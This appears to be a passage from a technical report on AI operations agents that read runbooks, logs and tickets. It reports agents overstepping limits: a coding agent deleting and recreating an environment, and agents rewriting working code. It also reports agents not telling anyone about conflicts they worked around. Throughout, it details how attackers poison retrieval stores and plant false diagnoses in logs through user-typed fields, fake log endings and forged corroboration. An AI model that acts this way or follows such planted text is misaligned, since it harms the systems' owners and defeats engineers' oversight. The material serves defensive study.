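Grading a document by its edit permissions is more practical than asking people whether they trust it, because software can at least read the list of who may edit a page. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of who assigns trust labels in agent systems, calls it a strong assumption that users can say which tools or agents they trust. If a document's grade is too low, the shop can remove editors, or let everyone propose changes while the agent reads only the last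 approved version.

### Experiments with poisoned stores

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents it retrieves. An attacker can add false documents to the store the model searches, which researchers call poisoning. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) traces systematic attacks of this kind to PoisonedRAG (2025). *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that planted text can persist across queries and sessions. One edit to a runbook store could therefore affect every later incident with the same symptoms.

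Korn tested what a single false passage can do. The store held 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia, and the test used 921 factual questions for which an ordinary search returned a correct passage among its top ten. Korn then planted one false passage for each question. GPT-5-mini answered under four designs:

- The plain design reads the top ten passages once.
- The agentic design searches as often as it chooses.
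- The debate design gives each of ten copies of the model one passage and has them argue.
- The recursive design writes code to work through about 2,600 passages.

The false passage had two versions. One was an ordinary false statement, which Korn uses as a stand-in for outdated or mistaken documents. The attack version opened with the target question, so that the search would return it, and claimed that many outdated sources give the wrong answer. The table shows how often the model adopted the false answer, counting only questions that it had answered correctly from the clean store and for which the search returned the false passage.

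| Design | Ordinary false passage | Attack passage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The debate design gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with a clean store, so its results are weak evidence about debate in general. The recursive design did best against the attack, but it also had far more genuine passages to set against the false one. Korn can't separate the effect of having more genuine passages from the effect of the method.

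*ToxicRAG* (2026), which also plants one document per question, notes that an attack needs two things to happen. The search has to return the document, and the model has to adopt its claim:

*P*(success) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(adopted | retrieved)

For Korn's agentic design, this gives about 0.615 × 0.149, or 9%, with the ordinary false passage, and about 1 × 0.438, or 44%, with the attack passage. The attack made retrieval 1.6 times as likely and adoption 2.9 times as likely, so most of its advantage came from getting the model to treat the other sources as out of date.

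*KEPo* (2026) reports a similar weakness in systems that organise their documents as a graph. Its planted text includes a forged history of how the facts changed, which leads models to prefer the planted version when sources conflict. The agent should therefore give very little weight to a document's own claim to be current, and take the date from the store's records.

The shop shouldn't expect its agent to do as well as Korn's did with the ordinary false passage. Every question in the test had a correct passage that the agent could retrieve, and it could find support for that passage by searching again. DB-17 may be the shop's only page on this fault. If so, further searches would find nothing to contradict it, and the agent could discover an error only by checking the live system. GPT-5-mini may also have learned some of the test answers in training, but a model can't learn the lag on the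 shop's standby that way.

Korn's agents also rarely reported a conflict. Under the attack, a grading model judged that the agentic design both answered correctly and pointed out the contradiction in 14.9% of cases. Only about half of those judgements were correct, so the true figure is nearer 7%. An agent like this would often work around a bad page without telling anyone, and the page would remain for the next incident.

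### Agents that edit runbooks

Agents have begun to draft runbooks as well as read them. D'Antonio and Xie's agent suggested edits that engineers at Amazon could turn into change requests. *FixItFlow* (2026) generates whole troubleshooting guides from past incidents. Its prompt requires each command in a guide to match earlier incident comments character by character. If an engineer mentioned a restart without giving the command, the guide may mention the restart but must not supply a command. This rule should reduce invented commands, but a guide would still copy a wrong or malicious command from the comments exactly.

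Suppose the anonymous comment on the shop's ticket had read "Purge the retry queue first, it clears this faster." An engineer in a hurry purges the queue, and the errors stop, but only because she had restarted the pool a minute earlier. An agent reviews the closed ticket and suggests moving the purge to the top of DB-17, and the on-call engineer accepts the edit. Three months later, another agent retrieves DB-17 and proposes the purge as its first step. The shop's rules still require approval, but the approver consults the same page. When the incident ends, the ticket is closed as a success, and the reviewing agent now counts two incidents as evidence for purging first.

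Even with no attacker involved, a stranger's remark went from untrusted to advisory without anyone testing it, and one claim came to look like several. Louck calls the loss of a source's label "laundering", and lists an agent's own summaries and faked agreement between sources among the ways it can happen.

The lowest-source rule would stop the grade from rising by itself. *Kairos* requires anything the agent writes to inherit the combined labels of everything it has already read. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies the same rule to an agent's memory and lets only the owner raise the grade. In the shop, the suggested edit would stay untrusted until the person responsible for DB-17 accepted it.

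Her review is useful only if she checks the edit against evidence other than the ticket. For example, she could replay the incident on a copy of the system, with and without the purge. She can't tell whether the edit is correct from how clearly it is written, because language models write clearly even when they are wrong. Reviewers also have little time, since the on-call engineers in the Amazon study gave documentation a lower priority than active faults. If agents propose 200 edits a year, ten of them wrong, and reviewers catch eight of those, two wrong steps enter the store each year. Each can affect more than one incident, unlike a bad reply on a ticket, because it stays in the runbook until someone removes it.

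A digital signature ties a named approver to an exact text. If anyone changes the text, the signature no longer matches and the agent can reject the page. But a signature can't show that the page was correct when it was approved, or that it is still correct. If an engineer had signed DB-17 when she verified it 14 months ago, the signature would still be valid today.

Version history lets engineers see when the purge moved to the top and put it back. If each step also links to the ticket it came from, a reviewer can see that both successes go back to one anonymous comment. But reverting the page doesn't remove copies that agents have saved in their own memories. *ClawMMU* addresses a related problem with checkpoints, which are saved copies of an agent's state. Restoring an old checkpoint can bring back information that its owner has since withdrawn, so the withdrawal has to survive the restore.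 Otherwise, the shop could delete the purge from DB-17 and an agent could propose it again the next day from a memory it saved the week before.

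## Outdated and misapplied runbooks

A runbook can mislead an agent even if nobody has tampered with it. A step can go out of date, as DB-17's failover did after the migration. A search about one fault can return a page that is correct for a different fault with similar symptoms. A search can also return a sound step without the warning its author attached to it.

### Good pages that mislead

Some of the best evidence on outdated instructions concerns coding agents. Before starting work on a software project, these agents read an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with runbook-like information such as the command that runs the tests. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a count showing that developers in 441 company code repositories had never changed 73.8% of these files after adding them.

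Editing an instruction file doesn't reliably bring it up to date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) traced three real instructions that became wrong when developers moved some code. Maintainers then edited the files 2, 13 and 4 times but left the wrong lines in place each time.

Some steps go out of date almost as soon as someone writes them. *StepFly* includes a study of 92 troubleshooting guides at Microsoft, in which faulty database queries made up 27.2% of the problems. These queries usually contained a fixed value, such as a time range left over from an earlier incident. An agent that ran such a query unchanged would search the logs for the wrong period.

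A misapplied page is harder to spot. Suppose the shop's standby is current and DB-17 is accurate, but the company that processes card payments has slowed down. Each checkout holds its database connection while it waits for the payment, so the pool fills up. The agent counts the connections, finds none free, and restarts the pool. This helps for a minute, until waiting checkouts fill it again. The errors last five more minutes, and the page's next step is a failover, which can't help because the database isn't causing the errors.

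The connection count misleads the agent here because both faults fill the pool. Say the database causes 60% of the shop's checkout failures and the payment company 40%, and the pool fills in 90% of database faults and 60% of payment faults. Once the agent has seen a full pool, the chance that the database is at fault is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.69

The check on the page has raised that chance only from 60% to 69%. The agent would learn far more by timing a request to the payment company, but DB-17 doesn't mention payments.

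A better guide includes a step for when it doesn't apply. One of the Microsoft guides, for drops in a service's availability, tells the reader to check for known errors, then recent code changes, then trouble in another service it depends on, and to call an engineer if none of them fits. DB-17 has no such step, and when one of its fixes fails, the next is more drastic. In D'Antonio and Xie's study at Amazon, every automated alarm had to link to its own page. This spares the agent a search, but the page can still be the wrong one, because an alarm identifies a symptom that several faults can share.

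Warnings can get lost in the search itself. D'Antonio and Xie's agent received five passages per search, chosen by maximal marginal relevance, a method for avoiding near-duplicates. The software picks passages one at a time and scores each remaining passage *d* by

score(*d*) = λ sim(*d*, *q*) − (1 − λ) max sim(*d*, *s*)

where *q* is the query, *s* ranges over the passages already picked, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. D'Antonio and Xie set λ to 0.2. In this standard form of the formula, that gives variety four times the weight of relevance.

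Suppose DB-17 has the warning "Never fail over while the standby lags" under a separate heading, and the search has already selected the passage with the steps. The warning shares many words with the steps, so its similarity might be 0.8 to the query and 0.9 to the steps, for a score of −0.56. A list of phone numbers with similarities of 0.4 and 0.3 would score −0.16 and be selected instead. These figures are invented, but the method does lower a warning's score for resembling the step it qualifies.

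A simple remedy is to search by passage and then give the agent the whole page. Most of the Microsoft guides were about 3,000 tokens long, and the model in the Amazon study could take 200,000, so five whole guides would usually fit easily.

### The Amazon wiki incident

In March 2026, staff at Amazon's retail business met to review several recent outages of its website and app. Amazon said in a statement afterward that one of them involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". But it called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have". It added that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

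Press accounts that draw on internal documents give AI a larger role. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's briefings described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues* repeats the newspaper's report that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any such rule and says the Financial Times has corrected some of its first claims.

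This outage is easy to confuse with two others, including a six-hour outage of Amazon's shop in early March that the company attributed to "a software code deployment". Roytburg's headline links the wiki advice to the site's crashes, but her article doesn't identify which outage the advice led to.

The other outage, at AWS in December 2025, lasted 13 hours. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error for that outage too. Fortune (2026) treats it as separate from the March incidents, and Amazon's statement excludes AWS from those incidents.

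Amazon's two claims about the wiki incident are compatible. Accurate advice might have prevented the engineer's error, and better containment might have kept most customers from noticing it. Amazon uses the word "cause" only for the lack of containment. The shop could describe a bad failover the same way, since losing 400 orders would require both an outdated page and a failover tool that doesn't check the lag. But if its investigators named only the missing check, DB-17 would still be wrong at the next incident.

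The statement leaves out what the wiki page contained, how old it was, and whether the tool showed the engineer the page's age. Amazon also has an interest in playing down the role of AI tools, which it sells and has pressed its own engineers to adopt. But it had little reason to invent the detail about the wiki, so the incident is decent evidence that this kind of failure happens, though not of how often.

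### When a page conflicts with other evidence

Researchers first studied conflicts between retrieved text and what a model had learned in training. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, 2026) summarises an early test, ClashEval, in which models used outside evidence when they had little confidence in their own answer, but could reject evidence that was too far-fetched. Plausible text is more likely to mislead a model. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when it also saw highly plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge.

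The DB-17 page is highly plausible, but the shop's agent learned nothing about the standby in training. It can only find evidence against the page elsewhere in its context, mainly in tool results.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this kind of conflict on four small open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one scenario, a calendar entry from an authoritative tool puts a meeting in Room B, while an outdated note puts it in Room A. With a plain note, the smallest model chose the outdated value 19% of the time and the other three essentially never did. They then made the note look progressively more current. When it looked most current, the smallest model followed it 63% of the time and the largest followed it every time.

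A date one day later than the tool's entry was enough to produce most of this effect. The larger models could read the dates correctly when asked, so they were probably misled because they understood the dates. A lag reading taken during the incident will normally be newer than any runbook. But if the agent's figure came from yesterday's report, a typo corrected in DB-17 this morning could make DB-17 look newer than the figure.

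Adding a source and date to each item raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, and removing the outdated item raised it to 100%. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect, and in some settings made results worse. The models tested were small and read the tool's value as fixed text without calling a tool, so the exact rates may not carry over to the shop's agent.

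Real changes are often harder to spot than two different room numbers. A record of the shop's migration wouldn't mention DB-17, so the agent would have to infer that the migration undermines DB-17. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later event invalidates something in an agent's memory without contradicting it outright. The best model tested scored 55.2%.

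Xu and Wu tested much stronger models. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asks for one convention and all the existing code uses another. For example, the file asks for progress messages with "print", while the code uses "logging". Two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

The agents' choices matched the file 90.1% of the time and the code 4.2% of the time. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the two in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex CLI went further and changed working code so that it followed the file. After 17 of these 20 rewrites, the project failed its own tests.

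Xu and Wu then repeated the runs with one more sentence in the user's instructions, which told the agent to follow the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and no agent rewrote existing code.

The agents weren't clearly wrong to follow the file, though. A team that writes "use print" may be trying to change its code, and the agents had little evidence of whether the file or the code was out of date. The shop's case is clearer because a lag of 40 minutes is a measurement, not a preference.

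Xu and Wu's explanation matters more for runbooks than the rate. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which instruction hierarchy training ranks lower. If the agent finds DB-17 through a search, the page and the lag reading are both tool output and rank equally. But if the shop pastes DB-17 into the agent's standing instructions, the page outranks the reading, and training meant to protect the shop from attackers would lead the agent to favour an outdated step over a current measurement.

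Mehtiyev and colleagues tested the three real outdated instructions they had traced: a command for running tests, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed 22 bugs with each instruction left outdated, corrected or removed, in a total of 732 runs.

With the outdated versions, agents used the old test command in 78 of 80 runs and the old folder from the procedure in 55 of 80. They used the old code location in none of 84 runs, because none of the bugs required it. So an outdated line did the most harm in a step that every task required. In a runbook, that would be an early check or the usual fix.

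The old test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so no tests ran. The failure looked like success because the agents had sent the output through a second program that finished normally. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of its fix therefore tested nothing. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, and in 130 of the 133 runs where they took an outdated path, they found the current one, typically within two more tool calls.

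This recovery is less reassuring for the shop. A missing folder produces an error message, but a lagging standby would accept the failover. The checkout errors might even stop, and the shop would discover the missing orders only when customers complained.

An agent can also obtain the right reading and then fail to use it. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, studied agents whose software saves long tool outputs to files instead of placing them in the model's context. With outputs saved this way, the agents computed the correct value about as often but reported it less often, because they answered from a different file. When the researchers told the agents which file to trust and the agents saw the correct value there, they answered correctly 99% of the time. The shop's agent might similarly have the lag in a saved log but rely on "standby healthy"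 from a status page.

### What the engineer sees

A human who approves the failover could catch the error, unless she relies on the agent too. Over-reliance means trusting advice more than its accuracy justifies, and there is little evidence of it among on-call engineers. Amazon's engineer followed bad advice, but that alone doesn't show over-reliance. If the tool was usually right and checking was slow, following its advice may have been reasonable. Amazon blamed "user error," which assumes that the engineer should have known better.

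D'Antonio and Xie didn't measure over-reliance, but their study describes conditions that could encourage it. The agent's first comment appeared a median of 36 seconds after a ticket arrived, so an engineer would often read its diagnosis before forming her own. The eight operators had some protection because they came from the team that developed the service, and D'Antonio and Xie stressed to them that they remained the decision-makers. An engineer at the shop who has never worked on the database would find it harder to notice that a confident comment was wrong.

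She may also see less than the agent did. The agent might shorten DB-17's third step to "the runbook recommends failover for persistent checkout errors" in its reasoning, then write to the engineer, "Recommended action: fail over to the standby database". Neither version is false, but both omit the page's date and the five-minute condition, and the message also omits that the idea came from a runbook.

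Mehtiyev and colleagues' results suggest that agents often leave out this kind of detail. Agents cited the instruction file before first using an outdated path in only 2 of 133 runs, and only 21 of the final replies mentioned that the instruction no longer matched the code. When the bug report named the broken function, Sonnet usually ran into the old test folder while checking its fix, and it reported the problem in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vaguer, Sonnet ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and reported it in none of the 20 runs. Perhaps a problem the agent has already worked around seems irrelevant by the time it writes its summary.

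Asking agents to report conflicts helps. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex CLI mentioned conflicts in 2 of 80 replies, but both agents reported them in all 160 runs once the added sentence asked for them. The shop needn't rely on the model for a freshness label, since software can copy the date from the store into the message.

Without that date, the engineer has no particular reason to look at the standby. If the agent's recommendations are wrong one time in ten and she accepts all of them, requiring her approval doesn't lower the shop's error rate.

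### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every step would slow down a repair while customers are waiting. Let *p* be the probability that a step is right, *c* the share of wrong steps that a check catches, *k* the cost of the check, and *L* the cost of taking a wrong step, with both costs in minutes of staff time. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With one, it is *k* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*. The check pays when

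(1 − *p*)*cL* > *k*

This assumes that there are no false alarms, meaning that the check never rejects a step that was right.

If *p* = 0.9, *c* = 0.95 and *k* = 2 minutes, the check saves more time on average than it takes when *L* is more than 2 / 0.095, or about 21 minutes. For DB-17's failover, *L* might be 600 minutes, the time needed to reconstruct 400 lost orders at a minute and a half each. The check saves 57 minutes on average and takes two, so the agent should run it before the failover. For the pool restart, *L* might be 5 minutes. A check would save only about half a minute on average, so the agent should restart the pool without checking, provided the restart tool has saved the connection count.

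Nobody knows *p* exactly, but it hardly matters for the failover, where the check is worth making unless the step is right more than 99.6% of the time. For the restart, the check is worth making only if the step is right less than 58% of the time.

The value of *c* needs more care, because having a check doesn't guarantee that it catches the error. Counting connections, for example, catches none of the errors caused by a lagging standby. A check can also fail silently, as the old test command did. If half the shop's checks never actually ran, *c* would fall to 0.475 and the threshold for *L* would double to about 42 minutes.

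False alarms raise the threshold too. If the check wrongly rejects a share *f* of right steps, and each rejection wastes *D* minutes, the condition becomes

(1 − *p*)*cL* > *k* + *pfD*

With *f* = 0.05 and *D* = 15, *L* has to exceed about 28 minutes. The failover is still far above that.

Faster checks have the opposite effect. Two minutes is a reasonable time for taking two independent readings of the lag. If the agent can instead read a single useful metric in six seconds, the threshold without false alarms falls to about one minute, and even the restart is worth checking.

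The formula also counts only the current incident. An outdated step stays wrong until someone corrects the page, so a check that leads to a correction saves *L* every time the shop would have used that step. Over *n* incidents the condition is

(1 − *p*)*cnL* > *k*

A single two-minute check of the restart would then be worth the time if the shop expected to use the step at least five times. But this holds only if someone corrects the page. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' 732 runs, no agent corrected an instruction file, and none of the replies that mentioned an outdated instruction suggested correcting it.

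## False advice planted by an attacker

DB-17's failover step is an honest mistake, but an attacker can also mislead the agent with a planted order or planted evidence. A planted order is an instruction to the agent, such as a fifth step added to DB-17 to send the customer table to an outside address. Planted evidence is text that gives a false diagnosis with a plausible remedy. For example, the attacker could add a log entry attributing the checkout errors to the newest version of the shop's payment software, so that the agent reinstalls the previous version, which he knows how to break into.

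The additions in SKILL-INJECT were planted orders. Korn's poisoned document stores contained planted evidence, but the model in that study only answered questions and couldn't change a system.

### Why treating text as information is not enough

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to treat instructions in retrieved text as information. This works well against planted orders such as the added fifth step, because sending the customer table away would do nothing for the checkout. The rule does much less against planted evidence:

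1. An agent that treats text as information doesn't act on an instruction merely because the text contains one.
2. It chooses actions by what it believes about the system, and it forms those beliefs partly from text in logs, tickets and runbooks.
3. Outsiders can write some of that text.
4. So an outsider can change what the agent does by changing what it believes, without giving it any instruction.

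A careful agent should give little weight to claims from strangers, but its protection then comes from knowing who wrote each piece of text. The rule about information is not enough, because an agent could follow it perfectly and still believe a stranger's account of the fault.

An agent that does well on the counterfactual test may even be easier for an attacker to steer. The test measures whether the agent's choice *d*(*P*, *s*, *I*) changes with the live state *s*. But the agent has only *ŝ*, the state as its tools report it, so its choice is *d*(*P*, *ŝ*, *I*). If it responds closely to *ŝ*, anyone who can alter *ŝ* can influence what it does.

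Some planted text combines an order with false evidence. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added text to log entries from simulated attacks and had GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, judge whether each entry was malicious. Plain orders telling the model to ignore its instructions never worked. Text written as if it came from a security administrator caused the model to miss 68% of the malicious entries. When the prompt marked every field as untrusted data, the share missed fell to 15%.

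Marking the fields helped less when the model had to summarise the entries. Claims of authority then misled it in 49% of cases without marking and 44% with it. A fake end to the log, followed by a verdict that all was well, misled it in 96% of cases without marking and 75% with it.

### The AI Oops study

The closest study to the shop's situation is *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026). "AIOps" is the industry's name for using AI to run computer systems. The attacker in the study doesn't know which agent or model the target uses and can only use the public website, as any visitor can.

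A visitor to an application can plant false advice in its logs, because it records errors and the entries often include what the visitor sent. A failed login, for example, may leave the username in the log, and an attacker can type a sentence into the username field. The attacker can also cause enough errors to set off an alert, so that the agent starts investigating while the planted text is in the logs.

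Pasquini and colleagues attacked three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Flash adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures. The planted evidence pointed to one of three harmful remedies: installing software from the attacker's source, returning to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

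The agent proposed the attacker's remedy in 162 of the 180 runs, or 90%. The rate was 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1, and even Flash with GPT-4.1 proposed it in 82% of runs. The attack needed few log entries. On the online shop, every hundred requests left only five or six planted entries, yet the attack worked in 55 of 60 runs.

The 90% is the share of runs in which another model judged that the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, whether or not anyone carried it out. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes. A bigger limitation is that the applications had no real fault. The attacker's requests had caused the errors, so there was little evidence for any other diagnosis, whereas in a genuine outage the real fault would leave evidence too.

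The researchers tested planted orders by combining ten well-known injection phrases with a harmful remedy and trying them on the social network, using ReAct and GPT-4o. None worked, and in about half the runs the agent recognised an attack and suggested countermeasures. Planted evidence had worked in all 15 runs with the same application, agent design and model. However, an order written for this particular agent might have done better than the stock phrases they used.

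Injection detectors caught little of the planted evidence. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of it, and DataSentinel, a research system, flagged 15%. In an extended version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues explain that the planted text fits the agent's task, whereas an ordinary injection tries to replace that task. They add that the developers of two of the detectors trained them mainly on ordinary prose, which looks different from logs. Planted advice would be harder to detect in a runbook, because a good runbook also contains a diagnosis followed by a remedy.

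The harmful remedies were also meant to look like common fixes, so that a human would approve them. The study didn't test any human reviewers, but Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and included it in its explanation. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might then trust the rest.

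### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and GPT-4.1, the newer one, was harder to fool. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the attack on current models. A recent survey, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), still relies on the original result.

In the closest test, *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and gave the logs to eight models acting as debugging agents. When the agents could apply fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. When the agents were told not to carry out fixes, that rate fell to zero for most of the models, but Llama still ran 30% of the commands. Sonnet's result is encouraging, but it may not extend to false evidence, since GPT-4o rejected every planted order in the AI Oops study and still accepted nearly all the planted evidence.

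*Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested false evidence on newer models, though with chatbots and mostly on biased or toxic claims. Commercial models without a separate safety filter were highly vulnerable to false evidence that looked credible. Filters made the attack less effective on models such as GPT-5.4 but didn't stop it. These results make it unlikely that newer models are immune to planted evidence, but they don't show how often it would lead a model to misdiagnose a server fault.

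Planted orders still work against some newer agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, researchers at the security vendor Tenet showed in August 2026 that text planted in operational logs could take over the coding agent Claude Code in nine of ten attempts.

### Removing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text from logs and other measurements before the agent reads them. During set-up, it sends requests containing a marker word to the application, then searches the logs for the marker to find which fields an outsider can fill. A language model writes a template for each kind of entry so ordinary software can find those fields later.

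When the agent requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of each such field with a label such as "User#12". The same contents always get the same label, so the agent can still see that one username failed 50 times. Engineers can read the original log.

This works because an application produces log entries in a limited number of known formats, and software can separate the fields. The agent also rarely needs to know what a visitor typed. The set-up produced 228 templates across the three applications, and none of the researchers' attacks succeeded when they repeated them. They didn't try attacks designed to get around the templates, and they recommend that people check the templates by hand.

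AIOpsShield had little measured effect on the agent's success rate. GPT-4.1 with the Flash design attempted 12 diagnosis and repair tasks three times each, and succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. But the agent failed five of the tasks in every run, so those tasks couldn't show whether AIOpsShield made it perform worse. The rest involved only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong port number, and neither depends on what visitors type. Suppose the shop's checkout failed only for customers with an apostrophe in their names. With AIOpsShield, the agent would see failures for User#12, User#31 and User#40, and couldn't tell what they had in common.

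The same treatment would make a runbook useless, because most of the useful information in a runbook or a ticket is in the free text. With that text replaced, DB-17 would consist of Step#1 to Step#4. The useful parts of a log entry about a failed login are the time, the error code and the name of the service, which all come from the shop's own software. Pasquini and colleagues make the same point about applications that answer questions from web pages, which would lose their purpose without the pages' text. Their defence also doesn't cover attackers who can poison an agent's other inputs.

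Outsiders can't normally edit the shop's runbooks, so the shop can protect them by controlling who has access. Tickets are harder to protect because customers are supposed to write them. The shop could have a separate model reduce each ticket to a fixed category, such as "payment refused" or "page won't load". This would limit what an attacker could tell the agent, but he could still get his ticket put in the wrong category. Pandey and Bhujang restricted their model's answers to a few fixed labels, but claims of authority still got 33% of malicious entries labelled benign.

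### When several sources agree

One defense is for the agent to believe a diagnosis only if several sources confirm it. This helps if the sources can't all be wrong for the same reason, but an attacker who can write to all of them can make them confirm a false diagnosis.

Suppose a claim is false, and let *a* be the probability that someone has planted it in every source the agent consults. All the sources then agree on the false claim with probability at least *a*, which limits how strongly their agreement can support it:

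*P*(all agree | claim true) / *P*(all agree | claim false) ≤ 1/*a*

The limit doesn't depend on the number of sources. Suppose the agent gives a diagnosis a 10% chance of being right and then finds three sources that confirm it. Each would always confirm a true diagnosis and would confirm a false one by accident 10% of the time. If the accidents are independent and nobody has planted anything, the chance that the diagnosis is right rises to about 99%. If *a* is 5%, it rises only to about 69%, whether there are three such sources or a hundred.

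One person can often write to many sources easily. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider that faithfully records requests passes the attacker's text on to every system that reads the log. The shop's error tracker, its alert summaries and a colleague's incident notes might therefore all repeat one visitor's sentence. *Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) describes a demonstration by Straiker, a vendor that sells protection against such attacks. Planted telemetry carried a remediation plan resembling a runbook, and an agent with orders to apply such plans carried it out. The planted record included three signals that seemed to corroborate one another, but all three came from a single web request.

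The shop can look for signs that several reports came from the same author. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends checking whether a single customer, access key or source accounts for a disproportionate share of the data, such as 90% of the failures reported for one tool. If every log entry that blames the payment software came from one visitor, the agent should count them as one report. An attacker who used many accounts would pass this check, so passing it doesn't prove that the sources are independent.

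### A forged log line and DB-17's step 4

Suppose a customer has received goods from the shop, but his payment failed and is waiting in the retry queue. If the queue disappears, the shop won't make its next attempt to charge him. He has never seen DB-17, but during the checkout incident he gets a line into the log attributing the errors to a blocked retry queue.

Step 4 of DB-17 is to purge that queue. The page alone isn't sufficient reason to do it, but the forged line seems to supply the rest. Because the two texts have different authors, the agent may treat them as independent evidence that the queue is blocked. But DB-17 contained step 4 long before this incident and would contain it whatever had caused the errors. The page is therefore almost no evidence that the queue is blocked today, and the agent has only the customer's word for it.

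The agent looks further and finds the same line in the error tracker, which copies it from the log. A ticket complains that payments seem stuck, but the customer could have written that too. The agent then finds that the queue is much longer than usual. The shop's own software counted the entries, so this reading is accurate. But failed operations go into the queue, so it would grow during any outage, and the customer could lengthen it further by placing orders that fail. A long queue is therefore to be expected whether or not it caused the errors.

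If the agent now asks for approval, it might cite the queue's exact length and step 4 of DB-17. Both details would be correct, but an engineer could verify them without learning whether the queue had caused the problem.

The agent needs a measurement that would differ if the diagnosis were false. A queue problem could plausibly stop checkouts if the program that retries failed operations held so many database connections that none were left for customers. The database can list its open connections and which program holds each one. If the retry program holds 3 out of 100, it isn't using them up, whatever the log contains.

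The customer can't type anything into that list. He could change the count only by making the retry program take up the connections, which would make his diagnosis true. Even then, the agent wouldn't need to purge the queue, because pausing the retry program would free the connections and keep the payments.

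## Designing an agent that consults runbooks without obeying them

In the case of the forged log line, the agent avoided deleting payments because it checked which program held the database connections. A model won't always think of the right measurement. The shop can rely less on the model's judgement by building a system in which DB-17 can influence what the agent proposes but not what it is allowed to do.

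### From a runbook page to an action

One such design has eight stages:

1. Retrieve the page with labels from the document store.
2. Turn its steps into proposals with preconditions.
3. Test the preconditions with read-only tools.
4. Draft a plan that cites the page and the measurements.
5. Submit each write action to a policy check.
6. Ask a person before any step that nobody can undo.
7. Carry out the step with a way to reverse it.
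8. Record where the agent departed from the page, and why.

In the checkout incident, the search software returns all of DB-17 with its trust grade, the date of its last check and a recheck flag on the failover step, all copied from the store's records. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which describes a design for software that supervises agents, also proposes recording every set of retrieved documents so that engineers can reconstruct what information the agent had when it made a decision.

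The model next rewrites the four steps as proposals. DB-17 states only one condition, the five-minute wait, so the model must infer the others from each step's purpose.

| Step in DB-17 | Precondition | Read-only test |
|---|---|---|
| Count the connections | None | None |
| Restart the pool | Connections are stuck, and will not fill up again at once | List which programs hold connections, and time a request to the payment company |
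| Fail over | The standby has the same orders as the primary | Compare the last transaction on each database |
| Purge the retry queue | Nobody needs the contents | Read a sample of the queue |

The model may miss a precondition, as DB-17's author did, so the shop should also attach preconditions to its tools. The owner of the failover tool can require an up-to-date standby for every failover, and the model can add conditions but not remove hers. If she also forgets about the standby's lag, the shop has to rely on the model to check it.

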